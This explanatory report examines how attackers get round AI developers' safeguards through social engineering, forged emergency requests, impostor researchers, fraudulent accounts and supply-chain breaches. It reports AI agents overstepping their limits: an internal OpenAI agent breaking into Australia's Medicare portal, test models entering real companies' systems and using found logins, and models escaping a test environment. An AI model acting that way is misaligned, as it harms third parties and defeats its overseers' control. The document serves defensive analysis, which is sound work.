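Companies usually try to reduce phishing by sending employees fake phishing emails and showing a training page to anyone who clicks. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), from ETH Zurich, was the first very large test of this practice. The study followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Nearly a third clicked on at least one. Employees who saw the training page after a mistake did not become more resistant, and some results suggested they became more susceptible, possibly because the page gave them a false sense that the company was protecting them. Warnings attached to the suspicious emails did reduce clicking.

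*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees were randomly assigned to see one of several kinds of training, or none, when they clicked. Trained employees failed later tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. How recently employees had completed the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

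The wording of the email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, but nearly 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker who can try several stories will therefore gain more from finding the right one than the company gains from its training. Attackers also benefit from persisting. About a tenth of the employees had clicked on something after the first month, and more than half had by the eighth.

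In most cases employees spent a minute or less on the training page, which probably limited its effect. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail a later test. The training may explain only part of that difference, because conscientious people are probably more likely both to finish the exercise and to be careful with email.

Even the full 19% reduction in risk would help a company less than it seems to. Suppose a support team has 20 members, each with a 10% chance of falling for a particular story, and the attacker tries them all. The chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training cuts each person's risk by 19%, to 8.1%, that chance falls only to 82%. The average employee's risk is the wrong measure of the company's risk when any one employee can undo the safeguard.

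These trials tested email, mostly on people who could ignore a doubtful message with little consequence, whereas a support worker has to answer. Suppose a desk receives 1,000 reset requests a month and two come from attackers. If staff refuse whenever a caller makes them uneasy, and 3% of honest callers do, they will turn away about 30 honest people to stop at most two attackers. A manager who tracks customer satisfaction will hear about those 30 people. If every reset requires independent proof, such as a hardware key or a call-back, workers don't have to guess who is honest.

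## How are exemptions, emergency requests and escalation rules abused?

Some requests are too urgent to wait for independent proof. A detective looking for a kidnapped child may need a suspect's account details within the hour. A hospital's security team may need a model with fewer restrictions while ransomware is spreading through its network. Organizations write exception procedures for such cases, and whoever applies them usually has to decide before anyone can verify the story.

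A conscientious official will often grant a request because refusing a genuine one can do much more harm than granting a false one. Let p be the chance that a request is genuine, D the harm of refusing a genuine one, and F the harm of granting a false one. Refusing has an expected harm of pD and granting has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, so granting is better whenever p is greater than F / (D + F). If refusing a genuine request would do nine times as much harm as granting a false one, the official should grant any request with more than a 10% chance of being genuine. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the official should grant any request with more than a 1% chance.

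The attacker writes the story, so they choose how large D appears. A claim that somebody is about to die reduces the proof an official can reasonably demand. But the arithmetic assumes that the official has only two options, and a ten-minute phone call to the right number is often a third.

### Police requests without a court order

US police normally need a subpoena or a warrant to get information about an account from a technology company. Krebs on Security (2024) explains that an investigator can skip that step with an emergency data request, which attests that somebody will be hurt or killed unless the company hands over the data quickly. No judge sees the request. Most companies comply rather than risk a death by delaying, even though they may be giving a customer's details to a criminal. Verizon, the US phone company, received more than 127,000 police demands in the second half of 2023,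 including over 36,000 emergency requests, and provided records in response to about 90% of all demands.

A request looks official mainly because it comes from a police email address, so criminals break into police mailboxes. Bloomberg reported in March 2022, citing unnamed sources, that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to people who sent forged emergency requests in mid-2021. Discord confirmed that it had also complied with a forged request. In March 2023, US prosecutors charged two men with hacking a Drug Enforcement Administration portal that connects to 16 federal law enforcement databases. They allegedly belonged to a group that used fake emergency requests to threaten and extort people, according to Krebs on Security.

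By 2024 criminals were selling fraudulent emergency data requests as a service. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies dated 4 November, warned of a rise in criminal forum posts about such requests and in sales of stolen government logins. One criminal claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries, and another offered lessons for $100. Krebs on Security found a seller who charged $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request and promised refunds for failures. These claims come from advertisements, and some of the sellers may be cheating their customers.

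PayPal refused a forged request that claimed to concern a child trafficking investigation, although it included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and for laws that do not match the country the request supposedly comes from. A foreign police force, for example, would not attach a US subpoena. If doubts remain, the FBI recommends contacting both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. Only the authority can independently confirm the request, and only if the company looks up the authority's contact details itself.

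*Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* (Schneier, 2024) compares emergency data requests to a backdoor in encryption, which criminals will use as soon as it exists for the police. The comparison fits forged requests well, but it does not settle whether companies should abolish the procedure, because police also use it to find missing and suicidal people, and a company can verify who is asking without requiring a judge's signature.

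Kodex, a company founded by former FBI agent Matt Donahue, tries to do this. Officials register with Kodex before sending requests to the technology companies that use it, and those with a long record of valid requests get a higher score. Over 12 months, 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed (30%) failed a second check. Some of those may have come from real officers who made mistakes, so the share of forgeries could be much lower.

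When a score is based on past behaviour, a thief who takes over an experienced officer's account inherits the officer's good record, while an officer with a real emergency but no record starts with a low score. Criminals advertise Kodex accounts. Donahue replies that having an account does not mean a person can send anything, and that once one company receives a fake, Kodex can protect the others. He also warns about impostors who begin by asking a company only to freeze an account. Freezing an account discloses nothing, so the request seems safe to grant, but it makes the next request look like part of an established relationship.

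### What AI companies report

OpenAI (2025) requires governments to send all requests for user data through Kodex. An emergency request must describe the danger, explain why there is no time for a court order, and show how the data would help prevent the harm. A forger can write these explanations too, but they give the reviewer specific claims to check.

OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data, but it may withhold that notice in an emergency if the notice could put someone in danger. This makes sense when the user is a kidnapper, for example, but it also means that the victim of a forged request may not learn of it in time to object. A forged request for chat logs can do more harm than one for a phone company's subscriber records, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and an extortionist could use that material directly.

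In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. It complied far more often with formal legal demands for content, such as search warrants, providing data for 62 of 75. Anthropic received no emergency requests in the same period.

Neither company's report mentions a forged request, and no AI developer appears to have publicly disclosed one. This is only weak evidence that none has received one, because neither report has a category for forgeries. The nine requests for which OpenAI released nothing may have been fake, incomplete or not urgent enough. A few may also have been genuine, and somebody may have come to harm, but the figures would not show that either.

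AI companies have an advantage over Verizon, which had to handle about 200 emergency requests a day. OpenAI's number rose to 28 in the first half of 2026, but that is still only about one a week, few enough for a member of staff to phone the police force about each one.

### Posing as a researcher

Filters that stop criminals from getting help with malware also obstruct professional malware analysts, and similar filters may obstruct biologists who study dangerous viruses. Developers therefore relax some safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes its Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals advanced capabilities and less restrictive filters. Anyone can use the ordinary models to look for flaws in their own code, but the filters may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an attack on a known flaw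 works.

Applicants to the programme fill in a form about their work. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that its author was blocked in the morning and approved three hours later, and concludes that Anthropic looks for a public record of security work tied to a specific organization. This is one person's experience, but the criterion seems reasonable, since years of published research are hard to fake. It is easier to impersonate a real researcher, because anyone can read the published work and claim to have written it.

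OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity verification, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who provide more evidence that they defend systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey replaces the password with a secret held on a device, so the user has nothing to type into a fake login page.

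These checks answer different questions, and an impostor needs only one that nobody has asked.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | The applicant's legal name | Whether the applicant works in security |
| Public record of research | That somebody of that name does such work | Whether the applicant is that person |
| Hardware-backed passkey | That the person logging in has the registered device | Whether the original approval was sound |
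| Statement of purpose | What the applicant promised to do | What the applicant will do |
| Stored conversations | What the user did | Nothing, but the evidence arrives after the event |

An ID check combined with a public record is mostly enough to confirm that an applicant has the profession they claim. No check on the applicant can establish what they intend to do, so a real security researcher who wants to sell attacks to criminals would pass them all.

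When an enterprise requests access for its whole team, OpenAI also has to rely on the enterprise to know who is on the team. OpenAI's contract with the customer includes the statements made on the application form. An established company has a good reason not to lie in a contract, but a company that exists only on paper has little to lose.

Stored conversations matter most in these programmes because approved users send requests that would look alarming from anyone else, and a reviewer expects to see malware in their accounts. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, participants must let the company retain their data to monitor misuse, and approval covers only work on their own organization's systems unless they apply separately for external work. But organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for certain models can keep it for internal use. An impostor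 who obtained both approval and the retention exemption would face weaker filters and leave Anthropic much less to examine afterwards.

Attackers have much to gain from deceiving the vetting staff, because an approved account keeps working until someone withdraws the approval. An attacker who relies on prompts may have to find a new one whenever the developer improves its filters.

### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

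The best public evidence that people exploit special programmes concerns a different goal, copying the model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accounts violated Anthropic's terms of service and evaded its ban on commercial access from China.

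Much of the access came through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network included more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organizations, and it tightened verification for all three.

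The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which would not look excessive for a busy programmer. A reviewer examining one account at a time could easily have approved nearly all of them. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which revealed shared payment methods, synchronized timing and variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. Reviewing each application more carefully would have helped less than looking for similarities between applications.

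Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It also cites the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported, so it has an interest in how readers understand them. The announcement does not say that any of the accounts received a model with reduced safeguards. It shows that impostors gained access through programmes for researchers, but not that they obtained help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

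### False reports

An organization also has to handle complaints quickly, because a real victim of harassment or impersonation should not have to wait weeks. Attackers can exploit that speed to get an innocent person removed. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had taken down a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against individual activists and government critics. Some members ran fake accounts in a target's name and then reported the real account as the impostor. Meta described the network's aims but did not say how many targets lost their accounts.

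Commercial versions have succeeded more visibly. Vice reported in August 2021 that people were selling Instagram bans for about $60. Victims lost their accounts, and some then received offers to restore them for thousands of dollars.

There seems to be no documented campaign of false complaints against the users of an AI chatbot. Such a campaign would probably be harder to carry out, because a reviewer can check what the user actually wrote, however many complaints arrive. The complaints could still use up reviewers' time.

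Banned attackers can abuse appeals by telling the same story as wrongly banned users, who need their access back quickly. If the company restores access while it investigates, an attacker gets extra days of use, but waiting until the investigation ends keeps innocent users locked out. Anthropic has overturned about one ban for every thirty appeals, which suggests that it isn't easily persuaded, but that rate doesn't show how many of the rejected appeals were honest.

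A more serious kind of false report would use the chatbot. After OpenAI said it might refer conversations to the police, Futurism asked how the company would stop "swatters", who trick the police into raiding somebody's home. A swatter could pose as the target and type violent threats into ChatGPT. The log would then support the false accusation, so reviewers might report the target even if they all followed the procedure correctly. This attack is hypothetical, but it shows why reporting more conversations to the police wouldn't be enough to make the system safe.

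### The decision not to call the police

The Tumbler Ridge case shows the harm that can follow when a company alerts the authorities too rarely. The dispute is about judgement, not an attack on an AI system. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the suspect's first account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, in which the police say she killed eight people and injured about 25.

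OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had since loosened its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The new criteria allow for users who never mention the target, the means and the timing of an attack but may still be dangerous. OpenAI would refer the account under these criteria if it discovered it today. This is a significant concession about the old threshold, but it does not show that the police would have prevented the shooting.

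The government of British Columbia, where the shooting took place, blames management more than the rule. The province sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Much like the earlier plaintiffs, it alleges that OpenAI's leadership overruled its reviewers, and it argues that one phone call could have prevented the tragedy. No court has tested these allegations. The shooter's chats would help to settle how clear the danger was, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the province, and they remain unpublished.

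If the lawsuit's claims are true, a looser threshold alone would not have been enough, because the person reviewers escalate a case to can also stop it.

### Should the threshold be high or low?

The privacy case for a high threshold rests partly on the fact that many people talk about violence and never commit any. They write crime novels, research history, or describe angry thoughts they would never act on. If they expect a company to pass such conversations to the police, some will stop asking for help when they most need it. A referral can also cause harm directly. Critics quoted by Futurism worried about sending armed officers, who are unlikely to have training in calming people down, to somebody in a mental health crisis.

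Supporters of a low threshold point out that a ban does little to stop a violent person. It takes away one tool and warns the user that somebody has noticed. The Tumbler Ridge suspect opened another account. In SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used in Two High-Profile Violent Attacks* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, compares the company's position with that of a therapist, who must warn others on learning that someone will get hurt. AI companies have no equally clear legal duty, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026). The comparison is also limited because a therapist has met the patient, while a reviewer reads text from a stranger who may be writing fiction.

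To illustrate the disagreement, suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and ten of the users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 100 accounts to the police, including those of four attackers, while under a looser rule they refer 5,000, including those of nine.

The looser rule therefore finds five more attackers and refers 4,895 more people who would never have hurt anyone, so it is better only if missing an attacker does more than 979 times as much harm as a needless referral. A mass shooting is surely that much worse than a short conversation with a police officer, but the comparison is less clear if the needless referral leads to an armed raid. The comparison also depends on whether the police could stop the attackers once they knew about them. The right threshold for an AI company depends partly on what the local police do with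 a referral, which the company doesn't control.

Attackers can also exploit each kind of threshold. A person with real plans can avoid escalation under a rule that requires a named target and a date by leaving one of them out, while a rule that accepts vague threats lets a swatter trigger escalation with less fabricated detail. OpenAI's use of mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases should help with both problems, since an expert can weigh the whole conversation instead of checking for specific details. But it also makes the outcome harder to predict, and perhaps harder to challenge.

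### Three months before Canberra knew

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to report its own system's conduct. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the public models, accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Nobody had set out to attack the portal or to deceive the people responsible for reporting the breach.

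Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear about the breach for another eight days or so.

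The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The news reached his office 92 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had recorded what its agent had done, which was mainly a failure of detection. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. This delay is the hardest to excuse, because the company already knew. The Australian government took the last nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

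The choice of address probably lengthened those nine days. An agency that invites tips from the public has to expect mistaken and fraudulent ones, and a stranger's email claiming to have found a way into a government server could easily be a trick, so staff spent several days validating the claim before treating it as an emergency. Services Australia had no quick way to recognize a true and serious warning, just as a company that receives an emergency data request can't quickly recognize a real police officer. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had promised Canada direct points of contact with its police. A similar arrangement with Australia would have let the company reach someone who knew whom to call back.

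## How does a breach at a supplier reach an AI developer?

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier or shared software component that the target already trusts. Services Australia spent days deciding whether to believe a stranger's email, but a supplier rarely faces that delay. An attacker who takes over an AI developer's supplier inherits the developer's trust and may not have to deceive anyone there.

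### What suppliers can see and do

Five kinds of supplier matter most to a developer's safeguards. Discord, the chat service in the last row, is not an AI developer, but its vendor did a job that AI companies also outsource.

| Supplier | Example | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software | LiteLLM | Passwords and keys on the machines where it runs | Run code inside its users' systems |
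| Data vendor | Mercor | What a developer wants its model to learn, and the rules for grading answers | Supply or alter training data |
| Tester | Irregular | Unreleased models, often without their usual safeguards | Decide what a model can reach during a test |
| Analytics firm | Mixpanel | Who uses a service, and from where | Little to the model itself, but its records help a phisher |
| Support firm | Discord's age-appeal vendor | Complaints and identity documents | Judge appeals and restore access |

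Shared software is the easiest of these to overlook. A data vendor signs a contract and sends invoices, so somebody at the developer knows it exists. But an engineer can add a free software library with one command, and that library brings in others the engineer may never have heard of. Suppliers also have their own suppliers, so a developer that had carefully vetted Mercor would still have depended on the software Mercor used and on the people who published it.

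### How a security scanner let the thieves in

LiteLLM is a free library that lets programs send requests to AI models from many companies. It was downloaded 97 million times a month and was present in an estimated 36% of cloud environments, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Programs that use it usually hold keys, which are secret codes that identify a paying account with an AI service. A thief with such a key can use a model in the customer's name, including any version with reduced safeguards available to that customer.

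The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that looks for security flaws. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that their company ran Trivy as an automatic step in preparing its software. A hacking group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy. Because all the steps shared one environment, the compromised scanner could read the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish new versions. LiteLLM had also not specified a fixed version of Trivy to run, which left it open to a bad release.

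On 24 March 2026, the thieves published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. LiteLLM suspects that they used the account of a maintainer, someone entitled to publish the software (*Security Update*, 2026). They uploaded the files directly to the registry without changing the public source code, so reviewing changes to that code would not have revealed the attack.

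The malicious versions collected passwords and keys, including those for cloud services and databases, from the machines that installed them. Users who had set their systems to install a specific earlier version were safe. So were customers running LiteLLM's official packaged edition, because LiteLLM had locked its components to specific versions, a precaution it had not taken with its own scanner.

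Accounts differ on how long the bad code was available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined it after about 40 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital, which issues security warnings to England's health service, puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. LiteLLM advises users to check anything they installed before 16:00, by which time the files had been deleted. LiteLLM and NHS Digital both date the upload to 24 March. The Next Web dates it to 27 March, which is when LiteLLM last updated its notice.

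The difference matters for estimating the damage. LiteLLM gets 97 million downloads a month, or about 135,000 an hour, which makes roughly 90,000 in 40 minutes and 400,000 in three hours. Both figures overstate the number of victims, because many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a total of more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines. A company deciding whether to replace its passwords should assume the longest window, since replacing them needlessly does much less harm than leaving a thief with working ones.

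### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were investigating, but it did not answer specific questions about the thieves' claims.

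Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nobody has publicly established how the gang got the data. Researchers at the security company Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, and TeamPCP had announced that it wanted partners for extortion. One plausible explanation is that TeamPCP gave Lapsus$ stolen passwords.

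The Next Web presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's finding, but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. According to those sources, the stolen data consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that Mercor's poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. The identity documents could also be useful for labeller fraud, since they come from people who have already been accepted as experts.

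The size of the leak is a poor guide to the harm, since nearly three-quarters of the claimed haul is video and identity documents, while the rules a developer gives its graders might fit in a few files. According to The Next Web's summary of Wired's reporting, the thieves may have obtained details of how Mercor's customers select data, label it and train their models. A competitor would want those details to build a better model, while an attacker who read the grading rules for dangerous requests could infer roughly which ones the model was trained to refuse. No one has publicly confirmed that the leak contained such rules.

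Mercor's customers reacted differently to the uncertainty about what had left the company's systems. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic had made no public comment on its exposure by early April. None of them could resolve the uncertainty alone because Mercor held the evidence.

### How the leak reportedly helped outsiders find Mythos

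Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because it considered the model's skill at finding security flaws too dangerous for general release. The list of permitted users was therefore a safeguard, and the main one against someone whose requests looked harmless.

The group reportedly got past that list partly through the forum member's contractor job. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relaying Bloomberg's account, writes that the group also guessed the model's online location, using what the Mercor leak had revealed about Anthropic's past practices. That information was publicly available by then, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, so the group would not have needed any contact with the thieves.

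Citing documentation and a person familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported that the group had used Mythos regularly since, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic was still investigating but had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. That is reassuring about Anthropic's network but has little bearing on the safeguard, because someone who wants to misuse a model only needs to be able to use it, and access through a vendor is enough.

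| Link | What was lost | What the company confirmed | What others reported or claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Publishing credentials, then users' passwords and keys | Two malicious versions, probably by way of Trivy | OECD: over 2,500 organizations affected |
| Mercor | Personal data and perhaps customers' training methods | The LiteLLM attack had affected it | Lapsus$: up to four terabytes of data. Wired: training methods may be included |
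| Claude Mythos Preview | The limit on who could use the model | It was investigating a report of access through a vendor | Bloomberg: a contractor's access, plus knowledge from the Mercor leak |

The evidence gets weaker further down the chain. LiteLLM described its own failure in detail, but the connection between Mercor and Mythos rests on Bloomberg's reporting alone. The leak may not have been essential. The contractor's access probably mattered more, and a contractor who knew Anthropic's habits might have guessed the location without it.

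Nobody seems to have planned the whole sequence. TeamPCP was after credentials, and there is no sign that it was interested in any AI system's safeguards, so the theft from LiteLLM was not an organizational attack as defined here. The forum group's evasion of the access limit was one, if Bloomberg's account is right. Less than a month passed between the malicious upload and Bloomberg's report. A developer that asks only whether the thieves wanted to harm it will miss this kind of risk, because people who had no part in the theft can still use the leaked information.

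David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Mythos leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He may be right. If, for illustration, 4,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing or losing it, the chance that none of them did would be below 2%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was that a random online forum had managed it.

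The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the unauthorized access to restricting the model through vendors' environments instead of technical controls. The contrast is slightly overstated, since a vendor's environment can have its own technical controls. But the developer does not operate those controls and may learn of a failure only from a journalist.

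### Four developers and one tester

A tester's job is more delicate than a data vendor's because the tester runs unreleased models, often with some safeguards switched off. A mistake at this point in the supply chain, an accidental internet connection, let Anthropic's models break into real systems. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that three other developers' models had done the same in Irregular's tests.

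Anthropic disclosed its cases first, after reviewing 141,006 test runs and finding six in which a model had broken into a real organization. In the most serious break-in, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. OpenAI (2026) then reported that one of its models had broken into a real website in an Irregular test and operated the site with login details it found. Meta made its disclosure a day later, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google confirmed its own incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Sabin, 2026).

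| Developer | Disclosed or confirmed in 2026 | Models involved | Real organizations entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal test model | Three, before the later discovery of the January incident |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Not named | One |
| Meta | 5 August | Muse Spark 1.1 | One |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini | Three |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the four failures in this table to a single scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from an invented company. The company's name matched a real web address. Irregular had checked for such overlaps but missed this one. Because the environment was connected to the internet, some models targeted the real site, treating it as part of the exercise.

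Irregular's account fits the OpenAI case well but oversimplifies Anthropic's. The coincidence of names explains only one of the three scenarios Anthropic describes, so checking names more carefully would have prevented only some of the break-ins. All three scenarios involved an unintended internet connection.

The companies also explain the cause differently. Meta and OpenAI describe a misconfiguration, while Anthropic also cites a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures, so they had different expectations about internet access. If so, the weak point was the trust boundary between them, and apparently no one checked Anthropic's instructions to the model against Irregular's environment before the tests began.

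In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) put some of the responsibility back on the developer, questioning how Meta contains its models, watches for anomalies and authorizes reduced guardrails for testing. These questions are fair because the tester did not decide to remove the safeguards. Anthropic similarly writes that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

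Irregular's description of its working conditions suggests why a saboteur at a testing firm could go unnoticed. Developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a round of testing involves thousands of simulations. The logs are full of hacking by design, so ordinary monitoring software flags nearly everything, and a deliberate attack could be hidden among the permitted activity. The real break-ins happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

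Two other incidents that summer did not involve Irregular. In one, OpenAI's models escaped from a test in OpenAI's own environment through a flaw in another vendor's software, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them used outside accounts and services in ways it had not approved.

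In the British case, the institute began its test on 25 July, its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. By comparison, the earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first disclosure dated from April and was not discovered until late July. The institute knew its models were online and had reason to monitor the connection, while Anthropic and Irregular both believed there was no connection to monitor.

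When one customer found the problem, the others did benefit. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. With four separate testers, each developer would have had to find its own mistake. The public had to wait longer in Google's case. Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July, about seven weeks before Google confirmed anything. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports Google's explanation that "the model acted appropriately" because it stopped after detecting that it had reached the wrong systems. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but a weaker reason for silence about a fault in the testing, which other customers of such firms would have wanted to know about.

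### Mixpanel and Discord

A breach at a supplier with no access to a model can still make the model's users and the developer's staff easier to deceive. Mixpanel, an analytics company, records how people use its customers' websites. In November 2025 it detected a text-message phishing campaign, and an attacker exported data that included details of users of OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI said the records contained names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or keys.

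Mixpanel discovered the theft on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told its customers the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. In the 16 days between the discovery and the handover, a phisher could have impersonated OpenAI in a message that included a programmer's name and correct account number, and OpenAI did not yet know whom to warn. An analytics firm can count visitors without knowing their names, so most of the harm came from OpenAI's decision to send Mixpanel data that identified them.

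Discord let some users it had judged too young appeal by submitting a photograph of an identity document. In the autumn of 2025, attackers got into a system that an outside support firm used for these appeals, and Discord said that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their documents exposed. People claiming to be the thieves gave journalists far higher figures, which Discord rejected as part of an extortion attempt. The location of the breach is disputed, because 5CA, the firm that Discord named, denied that anyone had hacked its own systems.

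The age check was meant to protect children, and its appeals process left a supplier holding a collection of passports and driving licences. AI companies that check ages create similar collections. They can keep these collections small, and so limit what a thief could steal, by deleting each document once the appeal is decided.

### Do shared suppliers make developers safer?

The Next Web concludes from the Mercor breach that when competitors rely on the same supplier, one breach can expose all of them. Irregular's mistake seems to support this. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) made the same connection when only three developers had come forward, and described Irregular as a startup that top AI labs trusted to evaluate their most advanced systems.

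However, Anthropic says that outside testers offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone, and an independent view of its models. Independence matters because a developer has an interest in good results. In-house testing is also not obviously safer. OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment by finding a new flaw, while the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that somebody had left open.

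Part of the disagreement comes from treating different harms as one. Suppose four developers each do some job in-house, and each has an independent 10% chance of a breach in a given year. Now suppose all four instead give the job to a specialist with a 4% chance of a breach, which would affect them all.

| | Four in-house teams | One shared specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers affected per year | 0.4 | 0.16 |
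| Chance that at least one is affected | 34% | 4% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 0.01% | 4% |

The specialist is better on the first two measures and 400 times worse on the last. The relevant measure depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a powerful model without its safeguards needs only one developer to fail, so the second row is the relevant one, and sharing a good supplier helps. For stolen personal data, the harm roughly adds up across developers, so the first row is a fair measure.

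The last row matters when developers serve as a check on one another. If every developer used the same corrupt or careless tester, and it reported that a dangerous ability was absent, no rival's result would contradict it. With several testers, their disagreement might reveal the problem. This risk is a better argument against relying on a single testing firm than the break-ins are, because the break-ins would have caused at least as much harm if the four customers had used four different firms.

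The example also relies on the specialist being more secure, which depends on what it specializes in. Mercor specializes in finding experts. By September 2025, its annualized revenue had grown from $100 million to $500 million in about six months, and a company growing that fast has much to deal with besides security. Irregular is a security company and still overlooked an open connection. Expertise in attacking systems may not carry over to the routine work of checking one's own set-up before every test.

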